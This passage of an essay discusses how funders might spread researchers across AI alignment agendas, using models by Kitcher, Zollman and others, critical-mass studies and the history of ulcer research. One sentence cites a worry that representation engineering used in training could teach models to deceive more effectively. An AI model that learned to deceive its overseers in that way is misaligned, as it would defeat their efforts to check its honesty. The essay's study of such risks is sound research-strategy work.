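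Krakovna's main example of a disputed assumption is how similar future AI systems will be to current ones. Researchers who expect them to be similar have reason to experiment on today's systems, since the problems they find will probably recur in a more serious form, while those who expect them to be different have reason to work from first principles. Researchers also disagree about whether to write down what an AI should avoid or have it learn this from people, how abstractly to describe a problem, and whether a single unified system would be easier to make safe than one built from many limited parts. An agenda takes a position on each of these questions. Krakovna called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work somewhat controversial but thought it quite useful, because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions.

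This is a sensible way to look for approaches that fail independently, and it explains why funders might support work they expect to fail. It doesn't settle how much support to give. A combination of assumptions may be unique because everyone else has good reason to think it false, and there are far more possible combinations than researchers, so "reasonable" has to exclude a great deal. What counts as reasonable also changes. Krakovna suggested in 2017 that someone should study the safety of less common kinds of AI, such as agents produced by evolution strategies, which improve a system by repeatedly varying it at random and favouring the best variants. That suggestion looks less urgent now that large language models have become the leading systems.

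Anthropic plans around a different uncertainty, the difficulty of alignment. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the pessimistic one, the problem may have no solution, and the most useful research might be whatever persuades people of that in time. Anthropic wants research that covers the whole range from easy to extremely difficult.

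Research can cover every level of difficulty without covering every kind of approach. The research directions Anthropic lists as most exciting, such as supervising more capable models and studying how they generalise, all belong to a strategy it describes as driven by experiment. If alignment is extremely difficult because experiments on current models are misleading, these directions could fail together.

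Kitcher has a second model that applies to uncertainty of this kind. Researchers have to choose between two theories, exactly one of which is true. One could be that current alignment methods will keep working on much more capable systems, and the other that they won't. Let q1 be the probability of the likelier theory and q2 that of the other. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains an amount u1 if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false, which is worth (q1 − q2)u1 on average. If the community gives both theories enough people, it gains a smaller amount, u2, provided that the true theory overcomes its present difficulties. Let p be the chance of that. Dividing the field is better when:

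p × u2 > (q1 − q2) × u1

Suppose p is 0.8 and u2 is three-quarters of u1. The left side is then 0.6 × u1, so the community should divide unless it is more than 80 percent sure of the likelier theory. Kitcher treats the loss from backing a false theory as equal to the gain from backing a true one. For those who expect misaligned AI to be catastrophic, the loss is much larger than the gain. If it were three times the gain, the community would have to be more than 90 percent sure before putting everyone on that theory.

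### Whether ambition would divide the field unaided

None of this shows that funders need to act, because researchers might spread out without help. An unpopular approach offers less competition for credit. Kitcher explored this by imagining scientists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who worked on it has an equal chance of the prize, so a scientist's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. A scientist will leave the stronger method for the weaker one if that would improve their chance of winning.

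Ambition can help a research community divide its effort well. When methods respond quickly to extra people, Kitcher's prize-seekers divide roughly in proportion to the two methods' limits and come much closer to the best split than scientists who all choose the method most likely to be right.

In the example with 100 researchers, competition for the prize doesn't produce the best division of effort. When all of them work on the stronger approach, each has a 0.497 percent chance of the prize. Someone who left to work alone on the weaker approach would have a 0.488 percent chance, so nobody leaves. If a funder had placed 34 people on the weaker approach, each would have a 0.24 percent chance and could triple it by switching to the stronger approach. The best division therefore wouldn't last without outside support.

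This result depends on the size of the field. With 102 researchers, one would gain by switching to the weaker approach. With 200, about 25 would choose it without any encouragement. The ideal number is 84, but those 25 would already provide almost three-quarters of the possible gain. If alignment were a crowded field in this sense, funders could rely more on researchers' own ambition to divide effort between approaches.

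Credit in science usually goes to whoever makes a discovery first, which sociologists call the priority rule. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends the rule as an efficient way to distribute researchers among competing programmes when a second success would add little to the first. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, explains why the rule attracts people to the strongest programme. Since runners-up get nothing, researchers have an incentive to join the programme most likely to finish first, and more of them do so than if society rewarded every programme for its expected contribution. The rule encourages some division of labour, but it doesn't protect programmes that are unlikely to succeed.

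Romero objects that scientists get credit when they publish, before anyone has repeated their work. Other researchers could reproduce only about 39 percent of a set of psychology findings, and a biotechnology company could reproduce only 11 percent of 53 landmark cancer papers. Competition for credit is an even less reliable way to divide effort in a field like alignment, where independent checks are rare.

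The models also give scientists far more information than they have in real life. Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 researchers choosing between an easier and a harder project, both of which could eventually do equally well. Each was rewarded for how much they added to their project's chance of success. When everyone could see what the others were doing, they divided themselves well, with a majority on the harder project. Muldoon and Weisberg then placed them on a 35-by-35 surface and let each see only colleagues within a certain distance. At 12 units or less, most chose the easier project. Below 7 units, none chose the harder one. The researchers overestimated what they would add to the easier project because they couldn't see how crowded it was.

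Muldoon and Weisberg expect the priority rule to make this crowding worse. They also found that when researchers could see what everyone was working on but disagreed about how hard the projects were, up to about 12 percent of the 500 ended up on the wrong project, which was again the easier one. But in a group of only 50, about 17 percent wrongly chose the harder project, so poor information doesn't always leave difficult problems with too few researchers. In *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens (2013) accepts that the priority rule can leave a programme with far too many people and examines several ways this could happen.

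Funders can reduce this problem cheaply by paying for better information. Arb Research's catalogue, for example, shows newcomers roughly how crowded each agenda is. Better information would not be enough in the example with 100 researchers, because everyone there already knows the numbers and still has no reason to leave.

### Independent judgement against diversity

Some researchers distrust diversity as a goal. If people who started from different places have each concluded that one approach is the most promising, their agreement is evidence for it, and telling some of them to do something else for the sake of variety would ignore that evidence. Good research also depends on judgement about details that a funder can't see, and people seldom do their best work on an idea they think is wrong.

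Researchers' agreement that one approach is best is stronger evidence if they judged independently. Suppose each researcher has a 60 percent chance of picking the better of two approaches. If ten of them choose independently and all agree, the odds that they are right are about 58 to 1. If nine of them followed the tenth, the odds are 3 to 2. Many alignment researchers share the same courses, funders and incentives, so their agreement is some evidence, but considerably weaker than the same number of independent judgments would be.

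Dividing the field can help even when everyone rightly agrees on which approach is stronger, as in Kitcher's example. But agreement does reduce the benefit. If it raised the stronger approach's limit to 80 percent and lowered the weaker one's to 2 percent, about 13 of 100 researchers should still work on the weaker approach, but they would add only half a percentage point to the chance of success.

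Kitcher assumes that a scientist who seeks only the truth will work on the theory that looks likelier to be true. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, disputes this. It argues that when the evidence is divided 51 to 49, a sensible scientist would suspend judgement and want both theories explored. Even when one theory is well ahead, someone who cares about the truth may prefer a neglected question because more remains to be discovered. If that is right, many researchers would work on minority agendas without any incentive beyond a salary.

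This suggests a way to hedge without overriding anyone's judgement. A funder can pay people who already believe in natural abstractions, or are curious about it, and who would otherwise have to take a job on something else. It doesn't have to assign sceptics to the agenda. The diversity then comes from researchers' independent judgement. If nobody competent wants to work on an agenda, that is a reason not to revive it.

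*Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2018) offers some support for mixing styles of research as well as topics. It simulates scientists searching for the statistical model that generated a set of data. Some test small changes to the current consensus, some test its limits, some repeat the previous experiment, and some ignore the consensus and try random models. The last group helped the population find the true model faster, and an equal mix of all four types gave the best balance between finding the true model quickly, keeping it and producing repeatable results. But the scientists had only 14 models to choose from, one of which was always correct, whereas there is no guarantee that any existing alignment agenda will work.

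The best hedge may also be to fund different approaches within a large agenda. If more work on a popular agenda such as interpretability would lead to the solution, ten different ways of doing it could be more valuable than ten unrelated theories. As before, the test is whether one version would be likely to work after another had failed.

### Agendas that could do harm

In Kitcher's model of methods, the only harm from a failed approach is the wasted effort of the people who worked on it. But some alignment research could increase the danger from AI by making systems more capable, so that they become dangerous sooner, or by giving developers false confidence. Dung and Mai worry that using representation engineering in training could teach models to deceive more effectively instead of making them honest.

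The less likely an agenda is to succeed, the less harm it takes to outweigh the benefit of supporting it. In the example with 100 researchers, dividing the field adds at most 6.7 percentage points to the chance of success, or 2.7 if the two approaches are independent. A weaker approach that raised the risk of disaster by 3 points would be worth supporting if the gain were 6.7 points, but not if it were 2.7. For the approach with a limit of 1 percent, an extra risk of 0.2 points would cancel the gain. Nobody can estimate such risks to a fraction of a point, so a funder should be reluctant to support an agenda that is very unlikely to succeed and has any plausible way of making things worse.

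The objection that alignment research can speed up commercial AI applies to large agendas as well as small ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the largest alignment agenda, makes models much better at following instructions, which is one reason companies use it so widely. It has therefore probably done more to speed up commercial AI than any of the small theoretical agendas. If the risk from an approach grows with the number of people working on it, moving some of them to a harmless alternative reduces the risk even if the alternative fails.

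Whether an approach is harmful can also depend on how hard alignment is. Anthropic trains some of the most capable models in the world, partly in order to do safety research on them. If existing techniques are nearly sufficient, this approach may add little risk. If alignment is close to impossible, building more capable models brings the danger closer, and the safety research may not make up for that. Work that helps in one scenario can therefore do harm in another, and adding up each approach's chance of success ignores that harm. A funder can stop paying for an agenda that turns out to be harmful but can't withdraw a technique once researchers have published it, so it has to consider the possible harm before making the first grant.

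## When an agenda has too few people to succeed

Moving a few researchers to a weaker approach is most useful if the first few achieve the most. But they may achieve almost nothing until enough others join. Critical mass is the number of researchers beyond which adding another starts to raise an agenda's chance of success substantially, and a group that stays below it is a subcritical community. If alignment agendas have a critical mass, a funder could keep many tiny ones going without giving any of them a real chance of success.

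### Why a few people may achieve little

Researchers need colleagues who understand their work well enough to find its mistakes. Three people can form three pairs to discuss ideas, while ten can form 45. Journals and grant-makers also need reviewers who know the subject but had no part in the work. If all three members of an agenda write their papers together, nobody is left to review them.

Larger groups can divide the work more finely. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014), which simulates how scientists choose between theories, assumes that when more people share a theory, each can work on a narrower problem and the group can develop special tools. Someone working alone has to do the mathematics, write the software and apply for the grants. Small groups also struggle to attract and supervise students.

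A small group is also more likely to end because its members happen to leave. Suppose each member has a one in five chance of leaving in any year and nobody replaces them. A one-person agenda then has a 67 percent chance of ending within five years, a three-person agenda 30 percent and a ten-person agenda 2 percent. Even one departure can do serious damage if nobody else understood that person's part of the theory.

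A small agenda can get some of the help it lacks from researchers outside it. *Research collaboration in groups and networks*, a survey of Norwegian academics, found that members of research groups averaged 3.1 publication points and other academics 2.6, though the difference was statistically significant only in the social sciences. Academics who worked mostly in an international network together with local colleagues averaged 3.9. Productive people may find it easier to join networks, so this doesn't show that the networks made them productive. But an agenda with many outside contacts plausibly needs fewer members than an isolated one.

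### Kitcher's threshold model

Kitcher has a second return function for approaches that start slowly, speed up once enough people have joined, and level off when they have all the people they can use. The chance of success with n people is:

p(3n² − 2n³/S)/S²

As before, p is the highest chance of success the approach can reach. The chance reaches p when the agenda has S people, the saturation size, and adding more doesn't raise it. Kitcher took the curve's shape from an equation for population growth. Nobody has measured S for an alignment agenda, so the following figures assume that it is 40.

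| People on the approach | Share of p reached | Added by one more person (percentage points of p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 15.6% | 2.9 |
| 20 | 50% | 3.7 |
| 30 | 84.4% | 2.7 |
| 40 | 100% | 0 |

This function has no sudden jump. An added researcher helps most when the approach already has about 20 people, and much less when it has only a few or is nearly fully staffed.

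Suppose a funder can pay 40 people and has ten equally promising approaches to choose from, each with at most a 10 percent chance of success however many people work on it. If all 40 work on one approach, the chance of success is 10 percent. If four people work on each of the ten, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 2.8 percent. With four groups of ten, it is at most 6.3 percent. Two groups of 20 would do as well as one group of 40, provided that the two approaches can't both succeed. The threshold is therefore a strong argument against spreading people thinly, but it doesn't always rule out dividing them.

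Whether to divide a field depends on how large it is compared with S. Kitcher writes S as kN, where N is the total number of researchers, so k is the fraction of the field that one approach needs. (A high k is therefore bad news for a hedge here, whereas in his model of diminishing returns it meant that an approach responded quickly to extra people.)

When k is below 1/2, the field has enough people to saturate two approaches and should do so. When k is between 1/2 and 1, the field can saturate only one, but the best division still puts fewer than S people on the stronger approach, because the last few would add more to the weaker one. When k is 1 or more, everyone should work on the stronger approach. The table shows an example of each case, with limits of 50 and 10 percent and S still at 40.

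| Researchers | k | Best split (stronger / weaker) | Chance of success with everyone on the stronger | Chance of success with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 20 / 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 60 | 0.67 | 38 / 22 | 50% | 55.4% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 40–60 on each | 50% | 60% |

A large field can thus gain even more from dividing its effort than it would under diminishing returns, but only if it puts enough people on the weaker approach. With 100 researchers, moving ten of them to the weaker approach achieves about 16 percent of the possible gain, compared with more than half under diminishing returns.

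If every alignment agenda had a saturation size of 40, the roughly 600 people in technical AI safety could fully staff 15 agendas, many more than one or two but far fewer than the 70 or so that exist.

### Why people have to move together

When each additional researcher on an approach adds less than the last, researchers who compete for credit have a reason to join an uncrowded approach. But if an approach needs a minimum number of people to succeed, the first researcher to join no longer has that reason.

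Suppose all 100 researchers are working on an approach whose chance of success can't exceed 50 percent, and the limit for another approach is 40 percent. Each researcher has a 0.5 percent chance of winning the prize. Someone who left to work alone on the other approach would have only a 0.07 percent chance, so nobody leaves, even though the field could raise its chance of success from 50 to 90 percent by splitting between the two approaches. Kitcher observes that a large community can get stuck like this because one person switching can't contribute enough to make the new approach worthwhile.

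If nine people moved together, each would have a 0.57 percent chance of the prize. None would gain by going back, and others would have a reason to follow. The field would settle at about 56 people on one approach and 44 on the other, enough to saturate both. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can start such a move, since their students and staff go with them. He concludes that some "local autocracy" can make science more flexible.

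A funder can do the same by paying for a whole group at once. Funding one salary at a time would not solve the problem, because each recruit would have to decide before knowing whether anyone else was coming. Resolution's planned staff of 40–80 is roughly the right size for this example, but they will count as one large group only if researchers working on its separate lines of theory can use one another's results.

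Moving researchers in large groups also makes mistakes more serious. A funder who supports two groups of 20 has to reject more agendas, on the same poor evidence, than one who supports ten groups of four.

### When a large approach attracts still more people

Kitcher assumes that scientists all want the same prize and agree on what would win it. De Langhe and Greiff (2010) argue in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour* that this is a special case. Scientists often work to different standards. A standard is a set of shared ideas about which problems matter, how to solve them and what counts as a solution. People who share a standard compete for credit, but they all benefit when others adopt it, because they gain collaborators and a bigger audience. Someone who switches standards has to learn new methods and get to know a new community. De Langhe and Greiff compare this to the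 market for computer operating systems, where a new system struggles because programmers write software for the one most people already use.

In their simulation, scientists repeatedly choose between five clusters of work, each with its own standard. The attraction of a cluster for a scientist is:

the scientist's own preference for it + c × the cluster's share of output

Preferences are random numbers between 0 and 1, and c measures how much scientists care about a cluster's size. If c is 0, the clusters stay about equal. As c rises, the largest cluster grows. If c is 1 or more, all the scientists eventually join one cluster and never leave, because its size then adds at least 1 to its attraction and no preference for a rival can exceed 1.

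With 500 scientists and c at 1, one cluster took over after an average of 66 rounds. When scientists grew attached to the methods they had already used, this took about 390 to 520 rounds. Such attachment can therefore delay a takeover without preventing it. When c is below 1 and newcomers replace scientists who die, the leading cluster never includes everyone and eventually loses its lead.

The model can't show whether consolidation is harmful, because it gives the clusters no merit of their own and small differences at the start determine which one wins. The model also fixes the number of clusters, so nobody can found a new one.

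*A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* simulates scientists who can invent theories and who get less credit for adding to a theory that already has many contributions. A theory's attraction is roughly A^α/P, where A is the number of people working on it, P is the number of contributions they have made to it, and α measures the benefit of working together. A new theory has an attraction of 1. If α is 1.5 and 100 people each make one contribution per round, their theory is more attractive than a new one for about ten rounds and less attractive afterward. Theories in the simulation therefore rise and fall in cycles, and none keeps a permanent monopoly.

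These models predict different outcomes after a funder has paid for a block of researchers. In Kitcher's example, nine people are enough to start a movement that continues by itself. If size attracts people as strongly as De Langhe and Greiff suppose, a new group may shrink again when its grant ends, because a rival is still much bigger. A funder could then make switching easier, for example by paying for a textbook or for a translation of the agenda's results into terms that people in larger agendas already use. De Langhe and Greiff call such links gateways and mention that these would weaken the barriers in their model.

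### Estimates from British universities

The best-known attempt to measure critical mass is *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, by the physicists Kenna and Berche (2010). They used the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded universities' research. They turned each group's grades into a quality score, using the weights the government used to distribute research money, and plotted the scores against the number of staff.

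In most disciplines, quality per person rose with group size up to a breakpoint, then levelled off or rose more slowly. Kenna and Berche attribute this to a limit on how many colleagues one person can work with. In a small group, each newcomer can collaborate with everyone else, so quality per person rises. Beyond the breakpoint, the group splits into subgroups, and a newcomer adds little to the work of most colleagues.

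Kenna and Berche then asked where one more researcher would do the most good. Suppose quality per head is a + bN in a group of N people up to the breakpoint, B, and stays constant above it. Total strength is quality per head multiplied by N, so one more person adds about a + 2bN to a group smaller than B and a + bB to a larger one. The smaller group gains more if N is greater than B/2, which they define as the critical mass.

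| Discipline | Estimated critical mass |
|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or fewer |
| Applied mathematics, with some theoretical physics | 6.2 ± 0.9 |
| Philosophy and theology | 9.5 ± 1.5 |
| Physics, mostly experimental | 12.7 ± 2.4 |
| Medical sciences | 20.4 ± 4.0 |
| Computer science (three possible values) | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 |

Kenna and Berche think computer science has three values because it combines several kinds of research with different ways of working. They left out engineering because they found no clear pattern.

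By this definition, a group below critical mass is a worse place than a large group for the next recruit, but it isn't bound to fail. Kenna and Berche also describe such groups as vulnerable to extinction, but they used grades from a single assessment and didn't track which groups survived. In *Academic research groups*, a later restatement, Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015) reject the idea that quality jumps at some minimum size. They call the transition barely noticeable and acknowledge that some small groups do better than some large ones.

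### Objections and later tests

Good research may make groups large, rather than the other way round. University Alliance's *Funding research excellence* (2011) argues from the same 2008 grades that small groups that do well attract money and grow, while large ones that do badly lose money and shrink. It also finds no significant correlation between a group's size and its papers per person, or between size and how often other researchers cited those papers. University Alliance represented 23 universities that wanted the government to fund good work wherever it occurred, so it had an interest in this result.

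Kenna and Berche accept that success leads to growth but deny that it is the main cause of the pattern. They argue that if it were, quality would keep rising with group size until it reached the maximum possible score, but it levels off earlier. This counts against a simple version of the objection but doesn't rule out a mixed explanation, in which good groups grow until new recruits are no better than the people already there. Grades from one year can't show which explanation is right, because nobody assigned researchers to groups at random.

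Kenna also had a stake in the question as a member of Coventry University's small applied mathematics group, which submitted seven people to the 2008 assessment and scored below average. Kenna (2020) recounts in *Two cultures* that the university accepted the research on critical mass and hired more staff. In the 2014 assessment, the group ranked 12th of 53 by its share of papers in the top two grades. But the group's larger size may not explain the result, because managers submitted only nine of the more than 15 people who contributed to the research, and the new staff may simply have been good. The evidence would be stronger if several universities had enlarged some groups and not others.

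Panels may also favour large or famous departments. Pinar and Unlu (2020), in *Determinants of quality of research environment*, studied the grades that the 2014 panels gave to research environments, which include income and facilities. In some subjects, members of the Russell Group of large research universities with someone on the panel scored higher, even after allowing for measurable differences. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) summarises the same analysis and reports that size predicted a higher score in 28 of 36 subjects. Papers are graded separately, but similar prejudices could affect those grades too.

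Later evidence doesn't point to a sharp threshold. Kenna reports that quality again rose with size among the 53 mathematics groups assessed in 2014. But in 2021, the social sciences panel reported examples of world-leading work in both very small and very large units (REF2021, *Overview report by Main Panel C and Sub-panels 13 to 24*, 2022).

*Research groups* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015) studied individual laboratories instead of departments. Cook and colleagues asked 398 British biologists how many people worked in their groups and counted the papers each group had published over five years. Larger groups published more, but doubling a group's size raised its output by only about 48 percent. Each added member brought roughly two more papers, whatever the group's size, and the leader seemed to contribute much more than anyone else. They found no sign of accelerating returns and recommended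 funding more leaders with small groups.

This is good evidence against a threshold for laboratories, but the members of a four-person biology laboratory can use methods, journals and reviewers provided by thousands of other biologists. Four people working on an alignment agenda may have to supply much of this themselves. Kenna and Berche's data have a similar limitation, because their "group" is everyone in one discipline at one university. Those people may work on unrelated questions and have their closest collaborators elsewhere.

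Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, studied communities that more closely resemble agendas. They traced co-authorship in nine fields and found how many authors each field had when its separate clusters joined into one network. The number was 114 in research on cosmic inflation (the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast), 171 in quantum computing and 915 in string theory. Across all nine fields, it ranged from 18 to 6,285. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that such a network forms when researchers share questions and methods. The network isn't evidence that the methods work, and the range is too wide to give funders a general target.

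The studies make it likely that researchers benefit from having colleagues and that the benefit eventually runs out. They don't establish a minimum size for an alignment agenda, so a funder shouldn't reject a group of five because it has fewer than six people. A funder also shouldn't assume that the first five people always achieve the most.

### Whether theory needs fewer people

Theorists don't need laboratories, and many mathematicians work alone or in pairs. University Alliance's *Selectivity not concentration has driven excellence* (2009) notes that lone researchers can produce excellent work in mathematics, the arts and the humanities. If the same is true in alignment, several of the smallest agendas may already have enough people to succeed.

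With three people, the learning-theoretic agenda would be above Kenna and Berche's critical mass for pure mathematics and at about half their figure for applied mathematics. Its leader, Vanessa Kosoy, told the interviewer Will Petillo that she started it alone in her free time. She published her ideas on the LessWrong forum, was invited to workshops and then got support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A grant from another funder later let her work on it full time. One person was therefore enough to start the agenda and produce work that funders thought worth supporting, though this doesn't show that three are enough to finish it.

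The comparison with pure mathematics is too favourable in one respect. Two pure mathematicians at a small university belong to a worldwide discipline with agreed definitions and plenty of qualified reviewers. Kosoy's agenda builds on established mathematics, including the theory of machine learning, so some outsiders can follow it. But it also includes its own concepts, such as infra-Bayesianism, an approach to learning when the real world may not match any of the learner's models. Outsiders have to learn these concepts before they can check much of the work.

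In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated application on Manifund, Kosoy describes a team of two, herself and Alex Appel, that is looking for a third researcher. The application raised nothing there, although the team had spent about $400,000 from five other sources in the previous year. Kosoy lists failing to find a suitable person, or hiring one who turns out not to be skilled enough, among the most likely ways for the project to fail. A grant for another salary may not give a group like this enough people to succeed, because few researchers have the necessary training.

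The value of that third researcher depends greatly on S. In Kitcher's formula, going from two researchers to three raises the agenda from 26 to 50 percent of its prospects if theory needs only six people, but from 0.7 to 1.6 percent if it needs 40. The gain is about 27 times larger in the first case, so disagreeing about critical mass can matter more than disagreeing about whether the agenda is promising.

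S may also change as the work proceeds. Two or three people might find the right definitions and prove the main theorems. Kosoy hopes eventually to prove that particular alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions. Turning such a proof into a system that companies could use would probably require experiments and many more people, including engineers. A theoretical agenda could therefore have enough people for its present stage but far too few for the next.

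### What a subcritical group costs

Kosoy's team spent $400,000, or about $200,000 per person. At that rate, salaries for ten groups of four would cost $8 million a year, the same as for one group of 40. In the example with S at 40, the ten groups would have at most 28 percent of the larger group's chance of success.

The researchers also take risks with their careers. De Langhe and Greiff point out that much of what scientists learn is specific to one standard, so they lose the benefit if they switch to another. Someone who has spent five years on a tiny agenda may have few papers that other employers can judge, and few colleagues who can recommend them. Berche and colleagues find that the field gains most when a newcomer joins a medium-sized group, but the newcomer can find more collaborators in a large one. Talented people may therefore be right to avoid a small agenda, even if everyone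 would benefit from several of them joining.

Training a recruit takes a larger share of a small group's time. If an agenda has only two researchers and each spends a quarter of a year teaching a recruit, the agenda loses a quarter of its research for that year. In a group of 40, the same amount of teaching would take little more than 1 percent of the group's research time. Some of the teaching may also benefit other agendas. MATS's *Agent Foundations* lists Kosoy as a mentor, and trainees who learn the mathematics from her can later work elsewhere.

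A group that is too small to succeed can also discredit its idea by failing, even though four people failing at something that needed 40 is weak evidence that it couldn't have worked.

Despite these costs, a funder may want to keep a group that is too small to succeed, so that a larger one can grow from it later. Its grant should then pay for teaching and clear written explanations as well as new results. If the first four people did only their own research, the next 36 would have almost as much to learn as if the group had never existed.

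## How long to support an approach that is losing

A funder who keeps a small group going so that it can grow later also has to decide when to give up on it. A funder who stops at the first bad result may lose an approach that would have worked, but continuing indefinitely means paying for ideas that nobody should still be pursuing. Philosophers of science call the middle course transient diversity, a period in which a community tests several approaches before settling on one. They have studied it mostly with computer simulations of what happens when the period is too short or too long.

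### How scientists can abandon the better option

The philosopher Kevin Zollman treats scientists as gamblers choosing between slot machines. For example, doctors might choose between two drugs with unknown success rates. In each round, every doctor prescribes the drug that currently looks better, counts the recoveries, learns a few colleagues' counts, and revises their estimates.

In Zollman's model, each doctor starts with a small random number of imaginary past successes, α, and failures, β, for each drug. The doctor's estimate of the drug's success rate is α/(α + β). After n patients take the drug and s of them recover, the estimate becomes (α + s)/(α + β + n). Doctors learn about a drug only if they or their colleagues prescribe it. Suppose a doctor working alone expects the first drug to work 25 percent of the time and the second 75 percent, when the true rates are 80 percent and 75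 percent. The doctor prescribes the second drug, sees it do as well as expected, and never finds out that the first is better.

A group can abandon the better option if misleading data reach everyone. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe a case in which doctors know that the old drug works half the time, but not that the new one works 50.1 percent of the time. Each doctor tries the preferred drug 1,000 times per round. Even though the new drug is better, 1,000 trials of it have about a 46 percent chance of producing fewer than 500 successes. A few such results can persuade every doctor to go back to the old drug. Nobody then collects the data on the new drug that could change their minds.

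Zollman compared complete networks, in which every scientist sees everyone else's results, with rings, in which each scientist sees the results of only two neighbours. The complete networks agreed sooner, but the rings more often agreed on the better option. When the better option gets unlucky results in one part of a ring, those results take time to reach the rest, so someone is usually still testing it when its results improve.

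Stubbornness can have the same benefit. A scientist who starts with four imaginary successes and four failures, and then sees eight successes in 12 trials, raises the estimate from 50 to 60 percent. One who starts with 44 of each raises it to only 52 percent. When Zollman made scientists extremely stubborn, with starting values of up to several thousand, the complete networks became the most reliable. A run of bad luck could not sway their members, who eventually had enough evidence to agree.

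The rings did worse than before because their members were now both stubborn and poorly informed. Many of these groups still disagreed when the simulation stopped after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concludes that limited communication and stubborn beliefs can each preserve diversity for a useful time, but that together they can prevent agreement permanently. The people who stay on a losing minority agenda are likely to be those who believe in it most. Since they are already stubborn, a funder shouldn't also isolate them from other researchers.

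### The case of stomach ulcers

Zollman's example is peptic ulcer disease. From the 1870s, researchers considered both bacteria and excess acid as possible causes. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people and reported that no bacteria lived there, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. In Zollman's account, this careful but mistaken study led researchers to abandon the bacterial hypothesis for decades. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, couldn't get his results published and was eventually fined.

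Robin Warren saw the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* in a human stomach in 1979. Other researchers doubted that it caused disease, so Warren's colleague Barry Marshall drank a solution containing it, fell ill and recovered with antibiotics. The two received a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Palmer's study may have mattered much less than this account suggests. For *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann searched 162 English-language papers published from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 mentioned acid. Most researchers therefore seem to have dropped the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published. Other laboratories had failed to reproduce earlier reports of a responsible microbe, surgeons were treating ulcers successfully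 by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and many doctors blamed stress.

The search covered one database and one language, so it can't show when the hypothesis lost support elsewhere. But it seriously weakens the case as an example of a misleading result spreading too fast. Radomski and colleagues doubt that the history of science offers a better one. They add that when a flawed study circulates widely, more people can notice the flaw.

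The bacterial hypothesis seems to have lost support over decades in which its supporters produced few results that others could repeat. A funder would have needed unusual patience to keep supporting it, and it's not clear that lack of money was the problem. Warren revived the idea without a surviving research programme to build on, using a silver stain that laboratories kept mainly for nerve tissue.

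### When less communication only slows learning

Zollman's result about communication depends heavily on how hard the problem is. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulation with 4 to 100 scientists, up to 6,000 trials per round and a better option that worked between 50.1 and 70 percent of the time. With ten scientists running 1,000 trials each, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better option worked 51 percent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 percent. At that rate, 1,000 trials of the better option have only about a 5 percent chance of producing fewer than 500 successes, so misleading results are too rare to matter much.

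Larger groups also had little to gain from a ring network. With 100 scientists and a better option that worked 50.1 percent of the time, scientists in complete networks found that option in 99.12 percent of runs, and those in rings found it in every run. But complete networks took an average of 20 rounds, while rings took 1,977. If a round lasted a month, the extra 0.88 percentage points would take more than 160 additional years.

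Limiting communication among scientists improves accuracy only when there are few of them, they collect little data at a time, and the options are almost equally good. The small theoretical agendas in alignment have few people and little decisive data, so these conditions may apply to them. But nobody knows how to measure an agenda's "success rate", and Rosenstock and colleagues warn that the models are too simple for anyone to tell which real communities they describe.

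Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that it would be odd to share less data when data are scarce. Scientists could instead share everything but demand more evidence before rejecting a theory, or some of them could keep investigating a theory that looks worse. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, likewise find that reducing connections is only one of several ways to avoid settling too early. They also compare community size, the strength of people's initial beliefs, learning methods that adapt over time, and weak ties between groups. The need for transient diversity is better supported than the need for fewer connections, since it holds in all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss.

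### Why too few scientists volunteer

If someone has to keep testing the option that looks worse, each scientist would prefer that someone else do it. In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) modelled scientists who usually choose whichever option has performed best so far but occasionally try the alternative. When they rarely tried it, groups did better in a ring, where each scientist sees only two neighbours' results. When they tried it more often, groups did better in a complete network, where everyone sees all results, because enough scientists were exploring to keep the group from dropping a better option too early.

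Scientists left to themselves will probably explore too little. Suppose a researcher who spends a year on an unpopular approach writes one fewer good paper, and the results are worth a fifth of a paper to each of ten researchers, including the one who did the work. The group gives up one paper and gains the equivalent of two, but that researcher ends up four-fifths of a paper worse off. Economists call this a free-rider problem. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that encouraging unpopular, risky science would sometimes improve results.

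Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had people play a game in which everyone could learn from everyone else's choices, and the players behaved as if they were leaving the exploring to others. But some were "lonely pioneers", who explored when nobody else would.

Credit for discoveries reduces the problem of free-riding, because in Kitcher's models an approach with few researchers offers each of them a larger share of the prize. But people get credit mainly for success. A researcher who spends three years showing that an agenda can't work may have little to show an employer, even though the result is useful to everyone else.

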